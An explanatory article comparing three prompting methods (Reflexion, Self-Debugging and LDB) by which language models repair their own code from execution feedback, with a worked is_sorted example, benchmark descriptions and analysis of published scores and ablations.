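# Self-repair of LLM-generated code from execution feedback: Self-Debugging, Reflexion and LDB compared

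## How a model repairs its own code, and how success is scored

A large language model can write a short program from an English description, but the first version is often wrong. In self-repair, the model revises its own program, usually after the program has been run and the results recorded. This record, called execution feedback, may be only pass or fail, or it may include error messages, wrong outputs or the values of variables during the run.

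Early work relied on human feedback. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) had people comment in plain language on a model's programs, and four turns of comments raised the share of problems solved from 30% to 65%. They also asked their models to predict a program's output on a given input, and even the largest mostly could not.

Three later methods work without a person and use prompting alone, with no further training of the model. In Reflexion (Noah Shinn and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a reflection on its failure and uses it in the next attempt. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Debugging, in which the model explains its code line by line or does a dry run, predicting in text what the code does on an input without running it. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang,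 2024) introduced LDB (Large Language Model Debugger), which runs the code and shows the model the real variable values block by block.

### The repair loop

Most of the procedure is common to all three.

1. The model reads the task description, often with a few tests in it, and writes a first program, the seed program.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program on the visible tests, which are the tests the model may see and use. If they all pass, the loop stops.
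3. If a test fails, the method turns the failure into feedback. Reflexion, Self-Debugging and LDB differ mainly here.
4. The model receives the task, the failed program and the feedback, writes a new version, and the loop returns to step 2.

A round is one cycle of running the program, getting feedback and rewriting the code. Zhong and colleagues allowed at most ten rounds, and *From Code to Correctness* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) set the same limit for every method it compared. Repair stops when the program passes the visible tests or the rounds run out. The last program is then scored on hidden tests, which are not used during repair.

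The stopping rule varies. If a task comes without tests, the model can write its own, but these may be wrong. In one Self-Debugging experiment, Chen and colleagues showed the model only one of three tests and had it judge whether its program was correct even when that test passed.

### A worked example

The appendix to the LDB paper contains a small task that shows the loop at work. The function `is_sorted` takes a list of non-negative integers and must return `True` if the list is in ascending order. It must return `False` if the list is out of order, or if any number has more than one duplicate. So a number may appear twice (the original and one duplicate) but not three times. GPT-3.5's seed program worked as follows, in slightly simplified form:

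```python
def is_sorted(numbers):
    for left, right in zip(numbers, numbers[1:]):
        if left > right:
            return False
    return not any(numbers.count(n) > 1 for n in numbers)
```

The failing test is `is_sorted([1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4])`, which should return `True`. The loop compares each element with the next and never finds a larger number on the left, so the function does not return early. The last line then checks whether any element occurs more than once. The number 1 occurs once, but 2 occurs twice, so `any` stops there and returns `True`. The `not` in front turns that into `False`, and the test fails.

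`numbers.count(n)` counts every occurrence of `n`, including the original, but the code treats the result as the number of duplicates. Changing one character to make the condition `> 2` repairs the program.

The test result alone gives little help in finding the bug. It shows an expected `True` and an actual `False`, and the program can return `False` from two places, the early return inside the loop and the last line. A model that sees only the output has to work out which one ran. The three methods differ largely in how they help it do that.

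The example also shows why the choice of visible tests matters. The task description printed by Zhong and colleagues lists four example calls, and the seed program gets all four right. (It returns `False` on `[1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4]` because three occurrences exceed either threshold.) With only those four as visible tests, the repair loop would have stopped at once with a false pass, meaning a wrong program that passes the tests used during repair. A bad repair can also produce a false pass. If the model deleted the duplicate check and returned `True` after the program's loop, the failing test would pass. If that were the only visible test, the repair loop would end with a program that accepts a list containing five 2s.

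### The benchmarks, and which tests the model sees

HumanEval, which includes `is_sorted`, is the most common benchmark. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 Python problems by hand, with an average of 7.7 tests each, and describe them in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Work on self-repair uses the examples in the task description as visible tests and scores the result on the benchmark's own hidden tests. The hidden tests also have gaps. HumanEval+ has 80 times as many tests, and according to the survey *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024), the additions showed that models' scores on the original set had often been too high.

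MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) looks easier. Austin and colleagues collected 974 short Python problems from crowdworkers, held out 500 for testing, and attached three tests to each. The median solution is five lines long. Some descriptions are vague, though. One asks for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle" without explaining what that means. On 100 problems that exist in both raw and hand-edited versions, the same model scored 63% on the raw versions and 79% on the edited ones. So a visible test in MBPP both checks the program and helps specify the task.

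Studies differ in how many of each MBPP problem's three tests they show the model. Austin and colleagues put all three in the prompt, and *Dr. Boot* (2025), a study of training models to repair code, also describes MBPP's tests as part of the prompt. The Self-Debugging and LDB experiments show only the first, so MBPP scores from the two setups are not directly comparable.

TransCoder is a code translation task whose problems come from *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020). That paper collected matching functions in C++, Java and Python from the programming site GeeksforGeeks, and counted a translation as correct if it gave the same outputs as the original on the same inputs. The self-repair studies use 560 C++ functions for translation into Python, each with ten tests, all of them visible. Zhong and colleagues justify this because anyone can produce the tests by running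 the C++ program, but it leaves no other tests to catch a wrong translation that passes the visible ones.

For HumanEvalFix, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (*OctoPack*, 2023) put one bug by hand into each of the 164 HumanEval solutions, in six programming languages, so that the code still runs but fails at least one test. Fixing these bugs is not strictly self-repair, because a person added them. In the original setup the model is given the unit tests or, in an easier variant, the function's written description instead. Shi and colleagues use the examples in the task description as visible tests, as they do on HumanEval. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 86.6% of the Python problems from scratch but repaired only 47.0% of the planted Python bugs. Models often returned the buggy function unchanged or added a new bug.

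APPS has 10,000 problems from coding competitions, half for training and half for testing. Most require a whole program that reads input and prints output, while HumanEval problems require a single function. *Dr. Boot* points out that the APPS tests are hidden, unlike those in MBPP. Any visible tests have to come from the examples in the problem statement.

LiveCodeBench also uses contest problems, but it records when each one appeared, so testers can limit scoring to problems newer than a model's training data. The sample tests in the problem statement are visible and the rest are hidden.

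### Two scores and how to convert them

Accuracy, which papers usually call pass@1, is the share of all problems whose final program passes the hidden tests. The label comes from the pass@k score in the HumanEval paper, which counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled programs passes every test. The label is a little misleading after repair, because only one program per problem is run on the hidden tests, but the model may have written ten others first.

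Repair success rate is the share of initially wrong programs that repair makes correct. *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) reports this rate for a single repair attempt as "fix@1", along with an adjusted pass@1.

The two convert into each other once the starting accuracy is known. Shi and colleagues had the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite write seed programs for HumanEval, and 126 of the 164 were correct, or 76.8%. That left 38 wrong ones. Their own repair method, MGDebugger, which splits a function into smaller parts, fixed 29 of them. The repair success rate is 29/38, or 76.3%. Accuracy after repair is (126 + 29)/164, or 94.5%. As a formula, with $a_0$ for the starting accuracy, $a_1$ for the final accuracy and $r$ for the repair success rate:

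$$a_1 = a_0 + (1 - a_0)\,r$$

Here that gives 0.768 + 0.232 × 0.763 = 0.945. (The two figures near 76% are a coincidence.)

The formula assumes that repair breaks nothing that already worked. A loop that leaves a program alone once it passes the visible tests satisfies this, provided those tests are correct. A loop in which the model also judges passing programs may not, because the model can rewrite a correct program and break it. A loop that stops on the visible tests never repairs a seed program that passes them but fails the hidden tests. Such programs count as wrong, so they limit the repair success rate however good the feedback is.

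Only wrong programs can improve, so the gain in accuracy cannot exceed $1 - a_0$, where $a_0$ is the accuracy of the seed programs. A method can therefore look weak merely because it started from good seed programs. Shi and colleagues ran MGDebugger on HumanEval with several models, and the counts in the last three rows are derived from their published accuracies.

| Model | Correct at start | Wrong | Fixed | Gain in accuracy | Repair success rate |
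|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 126 (76.8%) | 38 | 29 | 17.7 points | 76.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 130 (79.3%) | 34 | 22 | 13.4 points | 64.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 147 (89.6%) | 17 | 10 | 6.1 points | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 148 (90.2%) | 16 | 10 | 6.1 points | 62.5% |

The gain from repair was more than twice as large for LLaMA as for GPT-4o because GPT-4o had fewer wrong programs to fix. The repair success rate was about the same for both models.

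A larger gain in accuracy can accompany a lower repair success rate. Zhong and colleagues ran LDB with GPT-3.5 on HumanEval seed programs from different sources. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points on GPT-3.5's own seeds, which started at 73.8%, and by 3.6 points on programs that Reflexion had already revised, which started at 91.5%. LDB therefore fixed 15 of 43 wrong programs (35%) in the first case and 6 of 14 (43%) in the second.

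The repair success rate is less reliable when the seed programs are good, because it is then calculated from few wrong programs. With 14 wrong programs, one more fix raises the rate by seven points. One HumanEval problem changes accuracy by 0.6 points, and some published differences between methods are no larger than that.

The scores and the loop are common ground for the three methods. What each one hands to the model in step 3, after a failed test, is not:

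| Method | What the model gets back |
|---|---|
| Reflexion | Its own written reflection on the failure, kept in memory for later attempts |
| Self-Debugging | The test result, with its own explanation or dry run of the code |
| LDB | The real variable values around each block, with its own verdict on whether the block is correct |

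## Reflexion (2023): written reflections carried into the next attempt

When a program fails a test, Reflexion has the model write a few sentences about the failure and adds them to the prompt for its next attempt. Shinn and colleagues (2023) call this "verbal" reinforcement. Reflexion changes only the text the model reads, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would use many failures to adjust the model's weights a little at a time.

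Reflexion presents a method for agents in general and tests it on code, household chores in a text game (ALFWorld), and questions whose answers are in Wikipedia articles (HotPotQA). Because the method is general, its parts have names that sound odd for a programming tool.

### Actor, evaluator and self-reflection model

The actor makes an attempt at the task, which is a long series of moves in the text game and a function in programming. The evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or failure. The self-reflection model reads the attempt, the score and whatever is already in memory, and writes a reflection. The actor and the self-reflection model are both language models, each with its own prompt. The evaluator can be a language model, a fixed rule or a set of tests.

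Write $\tau_t$ for attempt number $t$, $r_t$ for its score, $sr_t$ for the reflection on it and $mem$ for the memory. With $M_e$ as the evaluator and $M_{sr}$ as the self-reflection model, one round is

$$r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad sr_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t,\, r_t,\, mem)$$

The new reflection then goes into $mem$, and the actor writes $\tau_{t+1}$ with the updated memory in its prompt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

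A score alone doesn't show which step caused a failure, so the reflection is meant to identify it. One task in the text game asks the agent to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, the agent saw both on desk 1, took the mug, went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. The attempt was scored "fail". The model wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. The second attempt succeeded in three moves.

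Reflexion keeps only the most recent one to three reflections in memory so that the prompt stays within the model's length limit.

A simpler design would skip the reflection and show the model only its last attempt. Shinn and colleagues compared the two on 100 HotPotQA questions, with the relevant Wikipedia text supplied. Accuracy was 8 percentage points higher with a written reflection than with the last attempt alone. A difference of eight questions is modest evidence, but it is the paper's most direct support for the value of the reflection itself rather than the second try.

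### The version for code

For programming, the evaluator is a set of tests that the model writes itself.

1. The model reads the task description and writes tests by chain-of-thought prompting, which means that it writes out its reasoning before the answer. Each test comes with a description in plain language.
2. A parser tries to build a syntax tree from each test and throws out any test that is not valid code.
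3. From the remainder, Reflexion draws at most six tests.
4. The model writes a seed program, and an interpreter or compiler runs it on those tests. If all of them pass, Reflexion submits the program.
5. If a test fails, the model writes a reflection. The next prompt contains the failed program, the test results and the reflection, and the model answers with a new function body. The loop then returns to the tests.

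Memory holds a single reflection here. On the third attempt, the model no longer sees what it wrote about the first.

The syntax filter catches tests with a missing bracket but not tests with a wrong expected output. Shinn and colleagues also note that functions are hard to test this way if they have random output, call outside services, or run in parallel.

The self-written tests are also meant to keep the benchmark's own tests out of the repair loop. Shinn and colleagues argue that Reflexion therefore qualifies for a pass@1 score, while Self-Debugging does not because it relies on the benchmark's tests during repair. Later researchers dispute the claim that these hidden tests played no part in Reflexion's loop.

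The reflection prompt is short, but the Reflexion paper's appendix repeats the actor's instruction under the heading for the self-reflection instruction. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), which presents a search method that also uses written reflections, gives a clearer example. Its prompt tells the model to explain in a few sentences why the program is wrong, for use in a later attempt, and not to include any code. In the worked example, a function `add` returns `a - b` and fails two tests, one expecting `add(1, 2)` to equal 3 and the other expecting 4. The sample reflection points to the minus sign and ignores the second test, which no correct program could pass.

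### One round on `is_sorted`

The seed program for `is_sorted` from the worked example rejects any list in which a number occurs more than once, though the task allows a number to occur twice. The tests and the reflection below are an illustration and not the output of a model. Suppose that these five tests survive the filter:

```python
assert is_sorted([]) == True
assert is_sorted([1, 2, 3]) == True
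assert is_sorted([3, 1, 2]) == False
assert is_sorted([1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]) == True
assert is_sorted([1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4]) == False
```

The seed program passes all but the fourth, where it returns `False`. The model receives the program, the list of passed and failed tests, and the wrong output. A good reflection would read something like this:

> My function returned False for [1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]. That list is in order, and 2 and 3 each have one duplicate, which the task allows. The call to count includes the original number, so my condition rejects a single duplicate. Next time I should return False only if a number occurs three times or more.

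With this in its prompt, the model changes `> 1` to `> 2`. All five tests pass and Reflexion submits the program.

Writing the reflection is the hard part here, and the model has only the code and the wrong output to work from. If it guesses wrong about which `return` line ran, it might blame the comparison in the loop and write a confident reflection that misleads the next attempt.

The fourth test matters just as much, because a model that misreads "more than 1 duplicate" when it writes the program may misread it again when it writes the tests, and expect `False` for `[1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]`. The faulty seed program then passes every test, and Reflexion submits it without any reflection. If the seed program were correct, it would fail the same test, and the model would have to notice that the test is wrong to avoid "repairing" a correct program into a wrong one.

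### Scores against GPT-4 alone

Shinn and colleagues compared Reflexion with GPT-4 writing one program per problem. The Rust problems came from MultiPL-E, a set of small compilers that translate Python benchmark problems into other languages. HumanEval Rust consists of the 50 hardest HumanEval problems. LeetCode Hard contains 40 problems rated "hard" that appeared after 8 October 2022, GPT-4's training cutoff.

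| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | Reflexion | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | +10.9 |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% | +8.0 |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | −3.0 |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | +4.5 |
| LeetCode Hard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% | +7.5 |

Reflexion's most important result is on HumanEval in Python, where it solved about 18 more of the 164 problems than GPT-4 did on its own, a gain equal to a little over half of the roughly 33 that GPT-4 missed. Shinn and colleagues published the run logs in their repository, with a warning that individual developers may be unable to repeat the experiments because GPT-4 was expensive and hard to access. Zhong and colleagues rescored the final programs from that repository and got 91.5%, so the reported score holds up.

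The doubling on LeetCode Hard looks dramatic, but it is a step from three solved problems to six.

One sample per problem is also a weak baseline. Reflexion calls the model several times per problem, to write tests, reflect and rewrite the code, so some of its gain could come from having more attempts.

These scores are from 2023. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96.3% on HumanEval and 93.8% on a cleaned set of 257 MBPP problems, using execution errors as feedback and at most five attempts.

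### False passes and the loss on MBPP

Reflexion made GPT-4 worse on MBPP in Python, which Shinn and colleagues attribute to the tests the model wrote for itself. They measured how often these tests were wrong, counting both incorrect programs that passed and correct programs that failed.

| Benchmark | Wrong, among programs that passed | Correct, among programs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 1.4% | 40% |
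| HumanEval, Rust | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 16.3% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 16% | 51% |

On HumanEval in Python, a program that passed its self-written tests was almost certainly right. On MBPP about one in six was wrong.

A false pass ends the loop, so no later round can correct it. Let $p$ be the share of problems whose final program passes the self-written tests, $f$ the share of those programs that are wrong, and $g$ the share of correct programs among those that fail. Accuracy is then

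$$a_1 = p\,(1 - f) + (1 - p)\,g$$

In every row of the table $1 - f$ is larger than $g$, so accuracy is highest, at $1 - f$, when every program passes. At these error rates the maximum is 98.6% on HumanEval and 83.7% on MBPP, both in Python. GPT-4 alone scored 80.1% on both, so Reflexion could improve on it by at most 18.5 points on HumanEval and 3.6 on MBPP.

MBPP in Rust had practically the same false-pass rate as MBPP in Python, so that rate alone doesn't explain why Reflexion gained 4.5 points in Rust. The room for improvement also matters, and it explains this gain because GPT-4 by itself scored only 70.9% in Rust, 13 points below the ceiling.

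A false failure does less damage because the program goes back to the model, which may identify the test as wrong and leave the code unchanged. If the rounds run out, Reflexion still submits the last program, which counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests, even if it failed the self-written ones.

On MBPP, if the measured rates describe the programs that Reflexion finally submitted, the formula and the final accuracy of 77.1% imply that about 73 of every 100 programs passed their self-written tests. Of those 73, about 61 were correct and 12 were false passes. Of the 27 that failed their tests, about 16 were correct anyway. The false passes therefore left about 12 problems unsolved, while the false failures remaining at the end did not lower the final accuracy.

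False failures can still do harm, and the MBPP loss is hard to explain without them. A wrong seed program that passes the self-written tests would have been wrong for GPT-4 alone too, so false passes of that kind limit the gain but cannot push accuracy below the baseline. To score lower, Reflexion must have lost some problems that GPT-4 alone got right. Unless the two runs started from different seed programs, a bad test must have rejected a correct program, which the model then rewrote into a wrong one that satisfied the test. The final program is then a false pass that resulted from a false failure.

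MBPP's descriptions are vaguer, so the model has to guess what a task means before writing tests for it, which makes the tests more likely to be wrong.

### Tests without reflection, and reflection without tests

Shinn and colleagues removed one part of Reflexion at a time to see which parts improved its results, testing on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust. They chose Rust because its compiler returns long error messages with hints. Each problem accounts for two percentage points of the pass rate.

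| Setup | Self-written tests | Reflection | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | no | no | 60% | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | no | yes | 52% | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | yes | no | 60% | 30 |
| Reflexion | yes | yes | 68% | 34 |

Without tests, the model could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing through every round and, according to Shinn and colleagues, damaged programs that had been fine. This is the paper's clearest sign that unneeded repair can make code worse.

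Without reflection, the model saw the failed tests and compiler errors but had to find and fix the fault in a single step. Shinn and colleagues report that the tests and the compiler caught errors, but the rewritten programs did not reflect what the errors indicated. They conclude that blind trial-and-error debugging, which several other methods used at the time, is ineffective on harder tasks such as complex Rust programs.

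That is a strong conclusion to draw from a difference of four problems. In the most favourable case, Reflexion solved the same 30 problems as GPT-4 alone and four more. If the two setups were equally good, there would still be a one in eight chance that one of them solved all four problems and the other missed them all. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty. Any problem that GPT-4 solved and Reflexion missed would weaken the evidence further. The same arithmetic applies to the drop from 30 to 26 without tests.

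The gap between 26 and 34 is better supported. It meets the one-in-twenty standard as long as the lower-scoring version solved no more than two problems that the other missed. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a model needs tests as well as reflection, but much weaker evidence that it needs reflection once it has tests. Reflexion's distinctive step depends on the second claim. The gain of about 18 problems on HumanEval in Python is much stronger evidence, but it comes from the whole method and does not separate the effect of reflection from that of the tests.

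### A smaller model

Reflexion did not improve the performance of starchat-beta, a small open model based on StarCoder, which scored 26% on HumanEval in Python both with and without the method. Shinn and colleagues averaged eight runs of each, and the scores varied by less than half a point from run to run, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a sizeable gain. They take this as a sign that only stronger and larger models can work out their own corrections.

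The explanation fits the result, but the experiment does not isolate it. A model that solves a quarter of the problems may also write poor tests that let many wrong programs pass, which would end the loop before any reflection. Or it may write sound tests and reflections but fail to turn the reflections into correct code. Either failure could produce the 26% score.

Reflexion's results depended on the type of task as well as the strength of the model. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find a product that fits a customer's request, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because Reflexion showed no sign of improving. They found the reflections unhelpful and concluded that the method struggles when a task calls for trying something quite different from the last attempt.

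## Self-Debugging (2023): explaining the code or dry-running it

Self-Debugging has the model write about its code, whereas Reflexion has it write about its failure. Chen and colleagues took the idea from rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer explains a program line by line to a rubber duck and often notices the bug while doing so. The model describes what its program does and compares that with the task, without being told what is wrong or how to fix it.

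Self-Debugging was tested on three tasks: writing database queries, translating C++ into Python (TransCoder) and writing short Python functions (MBPP). The models were Codex (an early OpenAI model for code), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open model StarCoder.

### Three steps and four kinds of feedback

A full round has three steps.

1. **Generation.** The model writes a program from the task description.
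2. **Explanation.** The model describes the program in words, or does a dry run of it on a sample input.
3. **Feedback.** A message states whether the program is correct. The verdict comes from running the tests or, if there are none, from the model itself.

The explanation and the message then go into the prompt for the next program. The loop ends when the verdict is "correct" or after ten rounds.

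Self-Debugging has four versions. The simplest tells the model only whether its code is correct. The second also gives the result of a failed test, either the wrong output or the error message. The third adds an explanation of the code to the test result, and the fourth adds a dry run instead.

Chen and colleagues call the dry run "execution trace feedback", but the model writes this trace itself. The interpreter supplies only the final output or an error message, and the model predicts the intermediate values. LDB, published a year later, records the actual values as the program runs.

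Codex learns the format from a few worked examples at the start of its prompt. For the chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the appendix also gives prompts with only instructions.

### The four messages on `is_sorted`

Suppose that the visible test for the faulty `is_sorted` seed program is again the call on `[1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]`, which should return `True`. The messages below are illustrations modelled on the prompts for MBPP, and no model produced them. The bare verdict is the same for every failed program:

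> The code above is wrong. Please fix it.

The model has to find the fault from the code and the task alone. With the test result, it also learns which input failed and how:

> The code above fails the given unit test: `is_sorted([1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4])` should return `True` but returns `False`. Please fix the Python code.

For the explanation, the model first goes through its own program:

> `for left, right in zip(numbers, numbers[1:])`: The loop pairs each number with the next one.  
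> `if left > right: return False`: If a number is larger than the next one, the list is out of order and the function returns `False`.  
> `return not any(numbers.count(n) > 1 for n in numbers)`: The function returns `False` if any number occurs more than once, and `True` otherwise.

The clue is in the last line, where "occurs more than once" does not match the task's "more than one duplicate". The model finds the bug only if it describes what the code does. If it copies the task's wording and writes that the line "checks for more than one duplicate", the explanation hides the mistake.

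The dry run follows one input through the program:

> `numbers` is `[1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4]`. The loop compares 1 with 2, 2 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 3 and 3 with 4. The left number is never larger, so the loop finishes. `count(1)` is 1, which is not greater than 1, but `count(2)` is 2, so `any` gives `True`. `not True` is `False`, and the function returns `False`. The list has only one duplicate of 2, which the task allows, so the condition should be `> 2`.

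This shows which of the two `return` lines ran, but a faulty dry run could point to the wrong one. If the model wrote that `2 > 2` is true, its trace would leave the loop early and also end in `False`. The trace would match the real output, so the model would have no sign of the error.

On MBPP, Self-Debugging adds one more message, because a program that passes the single visible test may still be wrong. After a pass, the model gets one chance to reconsider, and a revised program replaces the original only if it also passes the visible test. Reflexion has no such check. The extra message can catch a wrong program that passed the test, but it can also lead the model to break a correct one.

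### Database queries, where there are no tests

Spider is a benchmark of English questions about databases, which the model answers by writing SQL queries. The problems come without tests, so the model must judge for itself whether each query is correct.

Self-Debugging checks a generated SQL query in three stages. First, the model reads the question and works out how many columns the answer should have. Next, an ordinary database engine runs the query, and the model explains the query after seeing up to two rows of the returned table. Finally, the model compares its explanations of the question and the query and decides whether the query is right. It has no expected result to compare the returned rows with.

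In one worked example in the prompt, the task is to find customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as order status. The first query joins the two conditions with `OR`. According to its explanation, it returns customers with either status, so the verdict is "wrong". The second query uses `AND` and, according to its explanation, returns an empty table because no single order can have two statuses at once. The third query correctly finds the customers with each status separately and keeps those in both groups.

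Chen and colleagues first had Codex write 32 queries per question and kept the one whose result was most common. Repair with explanation then raised accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1%. With one query per question, it raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.8%. Having Codex judge a query without explaining it didn't help in either case, because it could rarely tell a wrong query from a right one that way.

Repair helped most on the hardest questions:

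| Difficulty | Before repair | After repair | Share of wrong queries fixed (net) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.7% | 92.3% | 17% |
| Medium | 84.5% | 85.2% | 5% |
| Hard | 76.4% | 80.5% | 17% |
| Extra hard | 63.9% | 72.9% | 25% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. It is a net figure because the model also judges correct queries here and may break some of them. Codex started with more wrong queries on the hardest questions, which explains part of the nine-point gain there, but it also repaired a larger share of them.

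The other models gained little. When each repaired a single query it had written itself, explanation raised accuracy from 71.1% to 72.2% for GPT-3.5, from 73.2% to 73.6% for GPT-4 and from 64.7% to 64.9% for StarCoder. Feedback that only marked the query right or wrong did as well or nearly as well. The paper's claim of a consistent gain of two to three points on Spider therefore applies only to Codex. GPT-3.5 gained more when it repaired Codex's queries, raising accuracy from 81.3% to 83.0%.

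### Scores with tests

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Second sample" is a baseline in which the model discards a wrong seed program and generates one new program. The StarCoder scores on TransCoder come from Chen and colleagues' October 2023 preprint.

| Benchmark | Model | Seed program | Second sample | Bare verdict | Test result | Test result + explanation | Test result + dry run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
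| TransCoder | Codex | 80.4 | 84.5 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
| TransCoder | GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 91.3 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| TransCoder | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| TransCoder | StarCoder | 70.0 | – | 72.9 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 73.6 |
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 |
| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
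| MBPP | StarCoder | 47.2 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |

Most of the gain comes from running the tests. Averaged over the eight rows, telling the model only that its program is wrong adds 4.7 points over the seed programs, and giving it the full test result raises the gain to 7.3. Even the minimal feedback requires running the code, because a failed test triggers it. For GPT-4 on TransCoder, showing the wrong output adds almost eight points more than reporting only that the translation failed.

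Explanation then adds 0.6 points on average. The two largest gains are for GPT-3.5 on MBPP, which solves ten more of 500 problems, and GPT-4 on TransCoder, which solves nine more of 560. GPT-4 solves one fewer MBPP problem with explanation than without.

The dry run lowers the average by about half a point compared with the test result alone. It helps in four rows and hurts in four. The largest change in the comparison is for Codex on TransCoder, which solved 21 fewer problems with the dry run added.

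The MBPP rows may understate the value of explanation for Codex, because Chen and colleagues had to cut the number of worked examples from six to three to fit the long explanations into the prompt. They also noticed that explanation matters less when the seed program is far from correct, because the model then ignores it and writes a new one. For example, one seed program was meant to perform run-length encoding, which records how often each value repeats in a row, but it counted each value over the whole list, and the repaired program kept almost none of its code.

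The second-sample baseline scores lower than repair from a bare right-or-wrong verdict in six of the seven rows that have both. The exception is GPT-3.5 on MBPP, where the second sample (72.6%) beat even repair with the test result (72.2%). The comparison favors the baseline in one way, since it uses the hidden tests to decide when to draw again, and repair in another, since repair has up to ten rounds while the baseline gets one new program.

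A model that writes worse code can still be good at repair. Codex's initial accuracy on MBPP is six points lower than GPT-3.5's. But when Codex used the test result to repair GPT-3.5's seed programs, it raised their accuracy from 67.6% to 73.2%, slightly more than GPT-3.5 did when repairing them itself.

### Without running the code

Chen and colleagues also tried the method without running the tests, so the model had to judge for itself whether its program was correct. The last column repeats the score with test results for comparison.

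| Benchmark | Model | Seed program | Bare verdict | Explanation | Dry run | With test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder | Codex | 80.4 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 |
| TransCoder | GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.7 |
| TransCoder | GPT-4 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.4 | 88.8 |
| MBPP | Codex | 61.4 | 57.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 69.4 |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
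| MBPP | GPT-4 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 80.6 |

Without test results, GPT-4's gain on TransCoder shrinks from more than eleven points to about one, and GPT-3.5 gains nothing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, as both models tended to approve their own first programs. On MBPP, Codex instead rejected correct programs. With only its own judgments of whether each program was correct, it ended 3.8 points below its seed programs, so it broke at least 19 correct ones. Similar damage occurred in Reflexion when its developers removed the tests.

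The dry run gets the top or joint top score in every row here, likely because it substitutes for the missing test run. The model predicts an output and can compare it with the expected value in the task description. Once the interpreter supplies the real output, the prediction is redundant, and the dry run can still contain mistakes.

### Why a dry run can mislead

Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, give a simple model of how a dry run fails. If the LLM simulates each step correctly with probability $a$, it gets all $T$ steps right with probability $a^T$. At 98% per step, it would get all 50 steps of a run right only 36% of the time, and all seven checks in the `is_sorted` dry run right 87% of the time.

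They also measure how much each kind of feedback can reveal about the location of a fault. Let $L$ be the faulty line, $b$ the pass or fail verdict, $y$ the program's output and $\tau$ the trace of a real run. The mutual information $I(L;\cdot)$ is the number of bits by which the feedback reduces the uncertainty about $L$. For a given program and test, the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict, so

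$$I(L;b) \le I(L;y) \le I(L;\tau)$$

and the verdict carries at most one bit. This agrees with the step from the bare verdict to the test result in the scores above.

A self-written explanation or dry run cannot contain new information about the fault, because the model derives it from the code and the test result, which are already in the prompt. It can only make that information easier for the model to use. This would explain why the gains are small when the text is right and why there are losses when it is wrong.

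One of the worked examples in Chen and colleagues' TransCoder prompt contains a wrong dry run. The C++ function adds up the products of all pairs of numbers from 1 to `n`. For `n = 3` it should return 25, but the Python translation returns 16. The translation's outer loop is `for i in range(n)`, so `i` takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The sum is too small because `i` never reaches 3, which leaves out 3 × 3 = 9. The dry run instead attributes the error to `i` starting at 0, which only adds zeros to the sum. The proposed correction, `range(1, n + 1)`, still works because it also changes the end of the range.

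An example like this teaches the model that a plausible account is enough. It may have contributed to the losses on TransCoder, though no experiment isolates its effect. Codex lost 3.7 points there with the dry run and StarCoder lost 2.8, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could work from instructions alone, changed by less than a point.

Later work treats the dry run as a skill that needs training. *CodeReasoner* (2025) describes a model that understands a program correctly but makes a mistake when simulating the run, and finds that models have trouble tracking complex string and list operations. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models on plain-language accounts of real runs, then rewarded them for predicting outputs correctly. This training improved how well CWM, a code model that had already learned from recorded runs, predicted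 the outputs of its own contest programs. Its accuracy rose from 58% to 80% on one set of problems and from 69% to 87% on another.

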